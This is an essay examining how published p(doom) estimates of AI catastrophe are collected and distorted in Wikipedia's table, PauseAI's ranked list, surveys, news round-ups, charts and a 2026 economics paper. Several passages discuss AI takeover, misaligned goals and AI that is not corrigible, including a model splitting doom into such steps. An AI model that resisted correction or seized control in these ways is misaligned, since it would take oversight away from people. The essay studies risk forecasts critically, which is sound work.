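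The table dates venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's estimate of 0% to 19 June 2024, the day an editor retrieved the source. The source is a New Yorker article dated 11 March, so Andreessen must have expressed his view by then. The table dates the estimate of Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, to 22 July 2025, when an editor retrieved a podcast episode from two days earlier. These errors are much smaller than the one in Legg's date, but they have the same cause.

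The rows for Booch and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, seem to contain a different mistake. Both are dated 7 December 2023, but they cite an article in the magazine *Fast Company* from 12 July 2023. Most likely someone read "2023-07-12" with the day and month swapped. Four other rows cite the same article. Jan Leike's has the July date, and Newton's, Roose's and Yudkowsky's have none. The mistake also shifts the date of an earlier estimate by Hendrycks, because a footnote describes his figure of more than 80% as up from about 20% "2 years prior".

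Counting Amodei, whose 2023 range is dated 2025, six of the 30 dated rows have the wrong date. Most of these errors would not mislead anyone badly. But a reader who sorts the table by date to see whether opinion has become gloomier will find Legg's answer, which is the oldest of all, between Max Tegmark's "more than 90%" of April 2025 and Lex Fridman's 10% of June 2025.

### Holden Karnofsky's limits on confidence

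The table lists Karnofsky, formerly of Open Philanthropy, at "10-90%" with the correct date, 29 August 2022. He wrote that he didn't have much sympathy for anyone "highly confident that AI takeover would or would not happen", and explained that he meant people who put the odds under 10% or over 90%. He did not offer the range as his own estimate.

He was also discussing a "nearcasting" scenario, in which transformative AI arrives in a world fairly similar to today's. On his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky compares nearcasting to asking where a ship is pointed now instead of where it will end up. This makes questions about transformative AI easier to answer because nobody has to predict how laws, companies and safety research will have changed by the time it arrives.

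Karnofsky's sentence gives the limits beyond which he thinks an opinion is overconfident. His own estimate presumably lies between them, but it could be 15% or 80%.

Even that holds only for the nearcast. Suppose he gave takeover a 12% chance if transformative AI came soon and a 4% chance if it came later, when people were better prepared. If he thought the two timelines equally likely, his overall probability would be the average, 8%, which is outside the range in his cell in the table.

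The table was less accurate in the March 2026 copy, which listed Karnofsky at 50% and cited an article in The Spectator. Somebody may have averaged his limits of 10% and 90%. Editors have since replaced the 50% with the limits themselves and added a footnote quoting his words, which show that he was criticising people with figures as extreme as Andreessen's 0% or Yudkowsky's ">95%". Readers who skip the footnote will see his range as just another estimate. Leike's row has the same "10–90%" with no footnote, so readers could easily assume that the two men meant the same thing.

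### Roman Yampolskiy and his many nines

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has the highest figure in the table, "99.9%–99.999999%". The row has no date, although both ends of the range come from sources published in 2024. The lower end leaves one chance in 1,000 of escaping doom, and the upper end leaves one in 100 million, which is 100,000 times smaller. The choice between them hardly changes an ordinary average, but in a geometric mean of ten people's odds, using the higher figure instead of the lower multiplies the group's odds of doom by the tenth root of 100,000, or about 3.2.

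The higher number comes from a post on X of 12 March 2024, in which Yampolskiy wrote "I am at 99.999999%" and linked to the list of p(doom) values published by PauseAI, the campaign group. Wikipedia's editors then used the post as a source, so PauseAI's list helped to produce an entry in Wikipedia's. PauseAI ranks people from most to least worried and puts Yampolskiy at the top. A wish to stand out in a ranking where another person is already above 95% would explain the eight nines better than a calculation would.

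Yann LeCun's row may have a similar origin. It cites TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*, which repeats Yampolskiy's 99.999999% and puts LeCun at "<0.01%, or less likely than an asteroid wiping us out". The article ends by referring readers to a list of p(doom) values that it doesn't name. Its definition of p(doom), which gives a biological weapon and a nuclear war as examples, closely resembles PauseAI's, and both describe LeCun as one of the three godfathers of AI. If TechRadar took LeCun's figure from PauseAI's list, Wikipedia is indirectly citing another compilation.

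The lower number, 99.9%, comes from a Business Insider report on Yampolskiy's interview with Fridman, which says he gave Fridman that figure as the chance of AI wiping out humanity within the next hundred years. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Fridman asks for the probability that superintelligent AI will destroy all human civilisation, and Yampolskiy responds, "What's the timeframe?" Fridman suggests a hundred years, and Yampolskiy then gives an argument but no percentage. Fridman had put Yampolskiy's estimate at "99.99 and many more nines percent" in his introduction.

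So Fridman chose the 100 years in the footnote, much as an interviewer in 2025 chose the 20-year time limit for Hinton's estimate. The quoted post on X gives no time limit, but the footnote appears to apply to both ends of the range.

Yampolskiy's argument is that controlling superintelligence is like building a perpetual motion machine, except that what must run forever is safety. Testing and mathematical proof can make people more confident that software is free of bugs. He says they might reach 99.9% but never 100%, so here the familiar figure refers to confidence in software and not to the chance of doom. If a system makes a billion decisions a second for a hundred years, he says, people will still have to deal with a problem eventually. A century is about 3.2 billion seconds, so the system would make N = 3.2 × 10¹⁸ decisions. If each has the same independent probability p of going wrong,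 the chance that none does is

(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN).

For an even chance of a century without a failure, p must be about 2 in 10¹⁹. No engineer could promise that.

This is a good reason to expect failures, but it implies human extinction only if one failure is enough to kill everyone. Fridman objects that a system that does something unintended is far from one that destroys civilisation, and he expects smaller accidents to warn people in time. Yampolskiy answers that the damage grows with the system's abilities. He also thinks small accidents act like vaccines, because people survive them, conclude that AI isn't so dangerous, and carry on. Both of his claims are plausible, but neither is nearly certain enough to support a probability of 99.9%, let alone 99.999999%.

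The footnote also omits the condition that somebody builds superintelligence. Yampolskiy told Fridman that he saw no good long-term outcome "if we create general superintelligences", and that "the only way to win this game is not to play it". The 99.999999% figure makes more sense as his estimate for a world in which that happens than as an overall forecast. Unless weaker AI was just as deadly, an overall forecast that high would mean that the chance of nobody building superintelligence was below one in 100 million. Yampolskiy would have little reason to argue for abandoning the technology if he thought that was so unlikely to happen. If he gives humanity even a 5% chance of stopping in time, his overall figure can't be much above 95%.

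Yampolskiy's figure is still cited. In September 2026, Axios used him as its first example when it explained that the odds of doom depend on whom you ask.

### How the table changed

Several websites host copies of Wikipedia articles, and some of these copies preserve older versions of the table. One from about May 2025 has 21 rows under the heading "Sample P(doom) values". By June, in the copy on PrivacyTools, editors had added 12 people and changed "Sample" to "Notable". A third copy dates from August 2025. With the version from March 2026 and the current one, they show how some of the entries changed:

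| | May 2025 | June 2025 | August 2025 | March 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows | 21 | 33 | 33 | 31 | 39 |
| Alphabetical | No | No | No | Nearly | Yes |
| Date column | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Explanatory footnotes | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 13 |
| Altman | – | >50% | – | >0% | >0% |
| Bengio | 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Karnofsky | – | 50% | 50% | 50% | 10–90% |
| Musk | 10–20% | 10–30% | 10–30% | 10–30% | 10–20% |
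| Yampolskiy | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9–99.999999% | 99.9–99.999999% |

None of these changes shows that anyone changed their mind. The table cites the same 2023 ABC News article for both Bengio's 20% and his 50%, and the 50% matches one of the inputs to his estimate. Musk's range gained ten percentage points between May and June 2025 and later lost them, but the table cited the same Business Insider article throughout. Sam Altman's ">50%" was based on his old, half-joking remark about the end of the world.

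Editors sometimes update a row because the person has given a new figure. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave 10% in a November 2023 post and 12% in an August 2025 interview. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz raised his figure from 60% to 70%. But each new number replaces the old one, so the current table doesn't show that either man had become more worried.

The table has also lost useful context. In May 2025, a footnote to Hinton's row gave a period of 30 years and the condition that AI is not "strongly regulated". The June copy and the current table include neither.

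The August copy also listed Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, at 0%. According to a footnote, he rejects the possibility of an AI catastrophe because he doesn't consider human extinction necessarily bad. Someone with that view could expect AI to replace humanity and still give a p(doom) of zero. Sutton was no longer in the table by March 2026. Andreessen's 0% remains without a footnote, so a reader can't tell whether he was predicting what will happen or judging what would count as doom.

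The table is much better than it was in March 2026. It now has a date column, more than twice as many explanatory footnotes, and corrected figures for Bengio and Musk. Some of the new dates are wrong, but a wrong date next to a link is easier to correct than a missing one.

### What a copy keeps

The article links its sources, which makes it easier to check than most lists of this kind. A reader can find most of the faults described here by following the references. The one in Legg's row, for example, shows that he answered in 2011.

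The article also warns that the predictions refer to different outcomes. In March 2026 it described "some debate about the usefulness" of the term, but it now reports that academics and news coverage have called the term "unhelpful" because people leave out the time frame, the conditions and what they mean by doom. It includes the suggestion that stating a p(doom) mainly signals membership of a group that takes AI risk seriously.

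One of the critics it cites is King, who argues in *Stop talking about p(doom)* that AI is the worst possible subject for introducing the public to explicit probabilities. People would have to accept an unfamiliar danger and an unfamiliar way of speaking at the same time, and King expects them to reject both. He suggests starting with harmless statements, such as a 60% chance of going to a party.

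Most of this context lies outside the table, so it is easily lost when the table is copied. One copy stored in March 2026 has the explanatory notes but not the list of references for the bracketed numbers beside the percentages, so its readers can't find out when or where Legg answered. Fuller copies keep the references but also old mistakes. PrivacyTools' copy, for example, lists Altman at ">50%", a figure that was no longer on Wikipedia by August 2025.

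Copying only the names and percentages loses far more information. Irving, Christiano and Emad Mostaque, a co-founder of the image-generation company Stability AI, all appear at 50%. But Irving's footnote restricts his figure to a world with superintelligence, and Christiano's figure includes outcomes in which most people survive but the future is ruined. Mostaque's figure comes from a post that reads "My P(doom) is 50%", and no footnote explains what he meant.

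Hinton's row is better because the editors put the labels "all-things-considered" and "independent impression" in the same cell as his two figures, so anyone who copies the cell also copies the labels. They could do the same for others. Hubinger's cell could read ">10% (AI kills all humans by September 2036)", and Legg's could read "maybe 5%, maybe 50% (extinction within a year of human-level AI; said in 2011)". Where the speaker gave no deadline, the editors could note that in the cell. The table would be wider and harder to sort, but anyone copying a cell would also copy the explanation unless they deliberately removed it.

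## The PauseAI list and its comparisons with everyday dangers

PauseAI, which campaigns to stop the development of more powerful AI, publishes its own *List of p(doom) values*. Unlike Wikipedia's alphabetical table, it ranks people by how worried they are, and it includes Russian roulette and shark attacks for comparison. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch database engineer and software entrepreneur, founded the group in 2023 after several years of reading about AI safety, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking.

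In May 2026 the PauseAI list had 31 rows. Twenty-two were for named people, including Meindertsma himself, with Roman Yampolskiy at the top and Yann LeCun near the bottom. Four were for groups (AI engineers, AI safety researchers, machine learning researchers and superforecasters), and five were for dangers unrelated to AI.

Each percentage links to its source. According to a paragraph above the list, people use different definitions of doom and often give no time horizon, "which makes comparing a bit difficult". This understates the problem, since the whole page is a comparison. An appeal to join PauseAI follows the last row and begins "However high your p(doom) is". The appeal is reasonable, because someone who puts the probability of doom at 1% can object to taking the risk as well as someone who puts it at 90%. Outside the campaign, Growiec and Prettner used the list to calibrate their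 economic model.

### How a range gets a rank

Several people on PauseAI's list gave ranges instead of single numbers. PauseAI doesn't explain on the page how it ranks a range, but the order suggests that it uses the midpoint. Dario Amodei, at 10–25%, comes just below Yoshua Bengio, at 20%, and just above one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, at 1 in 6, or 16.7%. Amodei's midpoint, 17.5%, falls between the two. Ranking him by the bottom of his range would put him below Lina Khan, at 15%, and ranking him by the top would put him above Bengio.

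An older version of the list, in which PauseAI ranked people from lowest to highest, provides better evidence. Reversing the ranking should have flipped every pair of rows, but four pairs kept their order. Khan still comes before Elon Musk, the safety researchers before Geoffrey Hinton, the AI engineers before Meindertsma, and Holden Karnofsky before Jan Leike. Sorting software usually leaves rows with equal values in their existing order, so these pairs are probably ties.

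Replacing each range with its midpoint would produce such ties. Musk's 10–20% would become 15%, the same as Khan's figure. Leike's range, which Wikipedia gives as 10–90%, would become 50%. Karnofsky's figure would also be 50%, whether the list uses his limits of 10% and 90% or the flat 50% that Wikipedia once used. Hinton's note reads 'Recently said "Kinda 50-50" on good outcomes for humanity. Earlier he mentioned 10%.' The average of 10% and 50% is 30%, which was also the safety researchers' mean answer.

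If Hinton's rank was calculated that way, it rests on a number he isn't known to have given. That number averages two remarks he made at different times about different things. An even chance of a good outcome leaves 50% for all other outcomes, including merely disappointing ones.

Midpoints work worst for people who gave a wide range because they didn't know. Leike's wide range puts him level with Emad Mostaque, who gave a flat 50%. Hinton's 2023 answer to CBS, between 0% and 100%, would also have put him at 50%, far above Bengio. Uncertainty also tends to raise the midpoint for anyone whose best guess is low, because there is more room above the guess than below it. Someone who changes their answer from 10% to "5 to 50%" moves up to 27.5%.

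A different kind of midpoint would change the order. Emmett Shear's range of 5–50% has an ordinary midpoint of 27.5%, but the geometric mean of the odds at its two ends corresponds to about 19%, which would put him below Bengio. Amodei would fall from 17.5% to about 16%, which would move his estimate from above to below the risk of one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette.

In PauseAI's defence, midpoints are the obvious choice, and sorting by the top of each range would have been far more alarming. Survey researchers use midpoints too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) offered people bands such as 40–60% and counted each answer as the middle of its band. But none of those bands was wider than 20 points, so the midpoint could be off by at most 10 points, compared with 40 for Leike's range.

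Other compilers avoid the problem by not reducing a range to a single number. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* draws ranges as ranges. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, gives the philosopher Toby Ord two rows in its list, one for a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 and one for a 20% chance that humanity loses control of its future if something more intelligent than people arrives this century. PauseAI's method would presumably have combined these into 15%, which is not Ord's estimate for either outcome.

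### Russian roulette, BASE jumping and sharks

The five comparison rows are ten pulls of the trigger in Russian roulette, a gunshot wound to the chest, a single pull, BASE jumping (parachuting from cliffs and buildings) every week for a year, and the yearly risk of a shark attack. Ten pulls make sense only if the player spins the cylinder each time, since otherwise the sixth pull at the latest would be fatal. The risk of death is then

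1 − (5/6)¹⁰ ≈ 84%,

which fits the row's place between Eliezer Yudkowsky's ">95%" and Dan Hendrycks's ">80%".

The odds in Russian roulette follow from the number of chambers, and people can estimate the other risks by counting victims, but they can't do this for extinction by AI. A reader who sees Amodei's estimate one row above Russian roulette could think the two figures are equally reliable.

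They also cover different lengths of time. If one BASE jump in 2,300 is fatal, jumping every week for a year carries a risk of about 2.2%, roughly six times the 0.38% that superforecasters gave for extinction by AI. But the 0.38% covers the whole period to 2100. Spread evenly over 75 years, it comes to about 1 in 20,000 a year, which makes the yearly risk from weekly jumping more than 400 times as high. Over the same 75 years, the weekly jumper would have about an 82% chance of dying.

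The figures also depend on different conditions. The gunshot row gives the risk for someone who has already been shot, much as some estimates of doom give the risk if someone has already built superintelligence. The shark row, if it is an average for the population, includes people who never go near the sea. It is also unclear whether that row covers attacks or deaths, and most shark attack victims survive.

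PauseAI could fairly reply that familiar dangers quickly give people a sense of scale, since few of us have any feeling for the difference between 2% and 17%. Hinton's remark that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing serves the same purpose. But rolling a six with one die is exactly as likely as dying from one pull in Russian roulette, and it would have given readers the same scale without the dread. PauseAI can say that dread is appropriate when the outcome is death. I think that is right for extinction, but PauseAI's definition of doom also includes disasters that most people would survive.

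Globaia's chart *How It Could Go* handles time better, because it converts forecasts into yearly risks only if they have a deadline. It also marks which question each person answered. Converted to a yearly risk, the superforecasters' figure is about half the 1-in-10,000 that Globaia gives as the limit for an existing dam, and the 3% from AI experts in the same tournament is about four times that limit. A dam is a less vivid comparison than a revolver, but it is closer to the question PauseAI wants to raise, because the limit is a risk that a society accepts on behalf of people who had no say.

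### Earlier versions of the list

Netlify, which hosts PauseAI's site, builds a trial copy when somebody proposes a change to the code, and several of these copies include the list. The copies are undated, but each has the number of its proposal, which gives a rough order, and their contents help to date them. Copy 79 already lists Shear as a former head of OpenAI, so it is from late November 2023 or later. Yampolskiy is missing from copies 79 and 109 but appears in copy 150, and his post linking to the list is from 12 March 2024.

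More exact dates should be available in PauseAI's public code repository on GitHub, since such repositories normally date every change. A copy of the repository stored elsewhere on the web has 2,175 recorded changes. According to the repository's instructions, outsiders can also propose edits to PauseAI's articles, including corrections.

| Version | Order | Note beside Hinton | Christiano's place | Comparison rows |
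|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79 and 109 | Lowest first | "chance of extinction in the next 30 years if unregulated" | Just above Khan, with a note | None |
| 150 and 158 | Lowest first | "wipe out humanity in the next 20 years" | Just above Khan, with a note | None |
| 180 | Lowest first | "Kinda 50-50" on good outcomes, earlier 10% | Between Meindertsma and Karnofsky, no note | None |
| May 2026 | Highest first | The same | Between Leike and the AI engineers, no note | Five |

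In the first version here, number 79, PauseAI's note on Hinton gave an outcome, a deadline and a condition, and the list ranked him near Vitalik Buterin, at around 10%. This may be the 10% that NDTV later called his earlier prediction. By number 150, PauseAI had shortened the deadline and dropped the condition. The current note has neither a deadline nor a condition, so it is less informative than the first.

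Paul Christiano rose from near the bottom to the upper half of the list. His early entry was ranked by a lower figure but carried the note "Cumulative risks go to 50% when you get to human-level AI", so readers could see both numbers. In version 180 the note is gone and he ranks just below the people at 50%. He still ranks below them when the list is sorted in reverse, so they aren't tied, and his figure is probably the 46% he gave for a future that humanity has irreversibly messed up. He published that estimate in April 2023, before any of these versions, so a change of mind can't explain his rise.

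Musk, by contrast, dropped from just above Bengio's 20% in versions 79 and 109 to below Amodei by version 150. The lower position fits the 10–20% he gave at the Abundance Summit in March 2024. The higher position fits 10–30%, whose midpoint is 20%. This could be a clue to where Wikipedia later got that range, though a flat 25% would also rank there.

Smaller details also disappeared or went out of date. The early note on Buterin's figure, "Specifically means AI takeover", was gone by version 150. PauseAI added Daniel Kokotajlo as an OpenAI researcher in version 109. Version 158 lists him as a former OpenAI researcher but still lists Leike as the company's alignment lead. The May 2026 list corrects Leike's job but places LeCun at Meta, which he had already left.

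Early versions of the list ended with the question "What about yours?" and offered an app to help readers think through the possible outcomes. The current version ends with an appeal to join PauseAI, whatever the reader's own estimate.

Translation introduced further errors. Pause IA's French version, *Classement p(doom) des scientifiques*, is titled as a ranking of scientists but includes Khan, Musk and the blogger Scott Alexander. In the English version, Meindertsma explains that the 60% he doesn't give to doom "consists largely of 'we can pause'". The French version states that the remaining 60% believe a pause is possible, as if the figure were a share of people polled. The warning above the English list that people often give no time horizon became, in French, a warning that they disagree about when a catastrophe is likely.

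Meindertsma's note shows how much his estimate depends on the success of his own cause. If 50 of those 60 points are for a successful pause, his estimate implies a 40/50, or 80%, probability of doom without one.

### Surveys that share a list with individuals

A row for thousands of researchers takes up as much room on the list as a row for Lina Khan. The surveys behind these rows also asked different things:

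| Group | Year | Outcome | Deadline | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety researchers | 2021 | A far worse future, for want of safety research | None | About 30% | 20% |
| Machine learning researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 100 years | 14.4% | 5% |
| Machine learning researchers | 2023 | The same | None | 16.2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | – | 0.38% |

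The machine learning figures come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which ran in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers of its 2,778 respondents, all of whom had published at leading AI venues. PauseAI ranks these researchers by a mean, apparently the survey's 14.4%, and mentions medians of 5–10% in a note. The mean is higher because a few people gave very high answers. If nine people say 5% and one says 95%, the median is 5% but the mean is 14%.

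Of the 22 named people on the list, 19 rank above this mean. If the list had used the researchers' median of 5% instead, the gap between the famous people and the field as a whole would have been wider.

The mean was only 1.8 points higher when the question had no deadline. A reader commenting on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* thought it far-fetched that much of the risk lay more than a century away. Different respondents answered each version, so chance may account for some of the gap.

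Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024) quotes in full another question in the series. Respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point, then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Their answers are therefore probabilities conditional on that assumption, and "extremely bad" could include outcomes other than extinction.

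Critics have attacked the survey. Only about 15% of the people invited took part, and a reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who weren't worried had ignored the invitation. If the other 85% would have averaged 5%, the mean for everybody would be 6.4% instead of 14.4%, but nobody knows what they would have answered. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* noted that the headlines had all been variations on a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied to such criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings had made the method look less robust than it is.

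PauseAI's list of May 2026 still used the 2023 results. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a 2024 survey and calls it the largest at the time, which must be a mistake, as the same page lists 2,778 respondents for the 2023 survey. In March 2026, the person who had posted a question about the 2024 survey on Manifold, a site where people bet on forecasts, was still waiting for its results.

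According to Globaia, the researchers answered in December 2024, and their median for catastrophe had doubled to 10%, again with no deadline. The doubling may reflect only a small shift in opinion, because people tend to give round numbers, and a median can jump from one to the next when only a few of them change their answers. In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave outcomes as bad as extinction at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording. If that share rises from 49% to 51%, the median can go from 5% to 10%.

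AI researchers seem less preoccupied with extinction when they aren't asked about it directly. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question about what worried them most, and only 3% named existential risk. This doesn't contradict a median estimate of 5% or 10%, because a person can think extinction has a one-in-twenty chance and worry more about something likelier. Even so, more than half of the researchers in a survey reported by Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems.

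The 44 safety researchers are a much narrower group. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* reports answers to two questions sent in May 2021 to people at places such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, OpenAI and DeepMind, with a request for responses from those who worked on long-term AI topics. The first question was about the risk to humanity's long-term future from too little technical safety research, and the mean answer was about 30%, which PauseAI seems to use. The second was about AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended, and the mean answer was about 40%. One respondent gave ranges, including 10–90%, and was left off the chart rather than plotted at a midpoint.

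People who choose a career in AI safety are likely to think the danger is serious, so one would expect their average to be high. Self-selection can have an even larger effect on the public. Kestin and Soares put a version of the AI Impacts question to people who had come to a talk at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, their median answer was already in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% for AI researchers. The question also included the assumption that companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may have raised their answers. PauseAI itself warns that the method behind the row for AI engineers "may be flawed".

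The superforecasters' row is the only group row based on a strict outcome and a fixed date, though the list shows neither. Its note adds that experts in the same tournament gave 3% for extinction and 12% for a catastrophe. PauseAI ranked the superforecasters' 0.38% and put the experts' higher figures in the note, which suggests that it wasn't only trying to frighten people. The 0.38% places the superforecasters directly above LeCun, but they are much less relaxed about AI than he is. On the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 question about smaller AI disasters by 2050, the median superforecaster gave 70%, higher than the experts' 62%.

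## News round-ups, shared graphics and research papers that reuse the lists

Journalists and researchers can copy a few famous people's figures from Wikipedia or PauseAI in minutes, while finding the original interviews takes much longer. The copies usually leave out explanations that the lists had kept, and some introduce new errors. A few compilers have gone back to the speakers' original statements.

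### Press tables and round-ups

Several rows in Wikipedia's table cite a *Fast Company* article that Wikipedia dates to 12 July 2023. That date is almost certainly wrong, probably because somebody read 12/07 as 12 July. Best of AI's *P(doom) is AI's latest apocalypse metric. Here's how to calculate your score* (2023), an aggregator's summary of the article, dates it 7 December 2023. December also fits the contents better, because the summary mentions Dario Amodei's range of 10 to 25 percent, which he gave on a podcast that October. The table's December dates for Grady Booch and Dan Hendrycks therefore match the article, though they conflict with Wikipedia's reference, and Jan Leike's July date does not match the article.

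According to its headline, the article will help readers calculate their "score". The summary describes a scale from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning a stronger belief that AI is likely to eliminate humankind. This makes Amodei's 10 to 25 and Eliezer Yudkowsky's 95 look like measurements of the same thing, although Amodei had described a civilisation-scale disaster, which most people might survive. The summary includes a warning that the definition of doom complicates matters, but not the definition either man had in mind.

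Best of AI also mentions a survey in which AI engineers had an average p(doom) of 40%. Techopedia, a technology reference site, has a chart of what seems to be the same survey, titled "Risk of AI ending the world". It also quotes the surveyors as saying that "we did not define P(doom) or a time horizon". Each engineer had to decide what the term meant, and the meaning in the chart's title was added afterwards. PauseAI's list probably uses this survey for its AI engineers row too, since it appears to rank them level with PauseAI's founder, who gives 40%.

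The same round-up reports an internal survey at Conjecture, a British start-up that works on AI safety. Staff there estimated a 70% chance of extinction from AI getting out of control, and 80% once they also counted misuse. The extra ten points come from the 30% of futures in which loss of control doesn't kill everyone, so a person who held both views would see a one-in-three chance of extinction in those futures. Conjecture's staff knew that the question was about extinction, but the engineers may not have had that outcome in mind, so comparing 80% with the engineers' 40% can't show that one group is twice as worried as the other.

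Definitions also vary within a single news outlet. In 2025 Axios defined p(doom) as the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity, and reported that Elon Musk would put it as high as 20%. In a September 2026 round-up, Axios gave the same figure for Musk but described "doom" as a catch-all for several kinds of catastrophe, including people using AI as a weapon. If terrorists killed everyone with a virus that a fairly ordinary AI model had helped them design, that would count under the second definition but not the first.

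A week after that round-up, Shendruk included her own table in an article urging readers not to trust such numbers. The table lists a name, a job and a percentage for Sam Altman, Amodei, Musk, Hendrycks and Yudkowsky, but no dates, outcomes or sources. She defines p(doom) just above the table as the probability that AI will cause human extinction, so readers will take all five percentages as estimates of that probability.

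Her choice of people makes experts look much gloomier than they do in the survey she cites. The four estimates other than Altman's ">0%" average about 53%, if one takes the middle of each range and treats ">80%" and ">95%" as exact. Further down, she charts the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which no group's median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was above 4.75%.

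Shendruk prints the table to show that famous people's estimates vary widely. Some of that variation comes from people answering different questions, but her table doesn't show this. A reader who saw that Amodei meant a disaster for civilisation and Yudkowsky meant everyone's death would still find a huge disagreement, but would have some idea of what it was about.

### Charts

People can share a chart without the page around it, so any explanation readers need should be in the chart itself. Globaia's interactive chart *How It Could Go*, which dates from September 2026 or later, includes more explanation than most. The shape of each marker shows which outcome the person was talking about: everyone's death, the end or permanent subjugation of humanity, loss of control, or things going very badly. An arrow shows where somebody has revised a figure.

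Globaia refers readers to the PauseAI and Wikipedia lists but says it plots only values it could trace to the person's own words. It removed the rest, so several prominent people have no marker. People who have spoken about the danger without giving a number appear in a separate band, each with a quotation. Under this rule, Globaia would quote Demis Hassabis's "definitely non-zero" instead of converting it to ">0%".

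Readers must hover over a row of the chart to see the wording, date and citation, so a screenshot loses all three. The chart's four marker shapes are also too few to encode time horizons and conditions as well as outcomes, although the notes say they do. Even marking only whether an estimate has a deadline and whether it is conditional would take 16 shapes for four outcomes (4 × 2 × 2). Globaia doesn't say how many people have seen the chart.

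Grey and Segerie's review of AI risks has an appendix on p(doom) that illustrates only Paul Christiano's view of the future, based on what he wrote in 2023, and so avoids the problem of comparing different people's estimates. The accompanying text defines doom broadly enough to cover extinction, permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilisation. That breadth suits Christiano's view, since he gave separate figures for several bad futures. The caption wrongly calls him the current head of the US AI Safety Institute, where he was head of safety.

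### Four probabilities for each famous name

Economists have used the lists as raw material for a model. *The Economics of p(doom)*, which the journal *Economic Modelling* published in 2026, is about transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. Growiec and Prettner divide the path to disaster into four probabilities:

- p₁, that transformative AI arrives within the period considered;
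- p₂, that it then takes over the most important decisions;
- p₃, that its goals are misaligned;
- p₄, that an AI whose goals start out well aligned is not corrigible, meaning that it can't or won't correct those goals when they turn out to be harmful.

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Disaster can come from an AI that is misaligned from the start or from one that goes wrong later, so

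p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If all four probabilities are 50%, the first route has a probability of 0.5³ = 0.125 and the second 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, for a total of 0.1875, or about 19%. Growiec and Prettner call this scenario "Radically Agnostic" and match it to Yoshua Bengio, whose figure on PauseAI's list is 20%. They do the same for eight other entries. The last column below gives the chance that AI takes over, stays benevolent and makes everyone rich. It is not in their table, but it follows from their model as p₁p₂(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄).

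| Matched to | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Doom in the model | Figure from the list | Benevolent takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% | 20% | 6% |
| Amodei | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% | 10–25% | 11% |
| Musk | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15% | 10–20% | 65% |
| Hinton | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 48% | 50% | 15% |

The first three rows give similar chances of doom but differ widely on the other outcomes. Musk's row gives an 80% chance that AI ends up in charge, and AI usually treats people well if it does. Amodei's gives a 70% chance that people keep control, and Bengio's gives a 50% chance that transformative AI doesn't arrive. A list that shows only the total chance of doom would make the three men appear to agree.

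None of these inputs came from the people in the table. One equation with four unknowns has infinitely many solutions, and Growiec and Prettner chose one for each person. They note under the table that the values are illustrations and that nobody should attribute them to the people named. They had found no expert estimates of the four probabilities, although Bengio had published something close to the first when he gave AI a 50% chance of reaching human level within a decade. Bengio's other input included people turning AI against humanity, as did Amodei's range. The model covers only AI takeover, so it reproduces both men's totals while leaving out the deliberate misuse they had counted.

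The text around the table also repeats or adds errors. It lists Altman among company heads who have mentioned estimates of about 10–25%, but his best-known answer was only that the risk was big enough to take seriously. It says Shane Legg "quotes 5-50%", although he wrote that in 2011. It gives LeCun's estimate as "a confident 0%", while the table has it below 0.01%. Hinton's 50% seems to come from PauseAI's note about a "50-50" chance of a good outcome.

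These mistakes hardly affect the main result. Because the true probability is so uncertain, Growiec and Prettner decline to predict it. They ask how large a risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for much faster growth, and how much the planner would pay to remove it. The answer depends mainly on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. They write the benefit of consumption C, measured in multiples of what people need to survive, as

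u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ),

and set the value of extinction at zero. A higher θ means more aversion to risk.

A simplified, one-off gamble shows why θ matters so much. Suppose people now consume ten times what they need to survive. If θ is 2, the formula becomes 1 − 1/C, so life today is worth 0.9 and unlimited consumption would raise that to no more than 1. The planner should refuse any gamble with more than a 10% chance of extinction. If θ is 1, the formula becomes the natural logarithm of C. Making everyone a billion times richer raises the value from 2.3 to 23, so the planner should accept up to a 90% chance of extinction. The planner therefore refuses when θ is 2 and accepts when θ is 1, whether Hinton's entry should be 15% or 50%.

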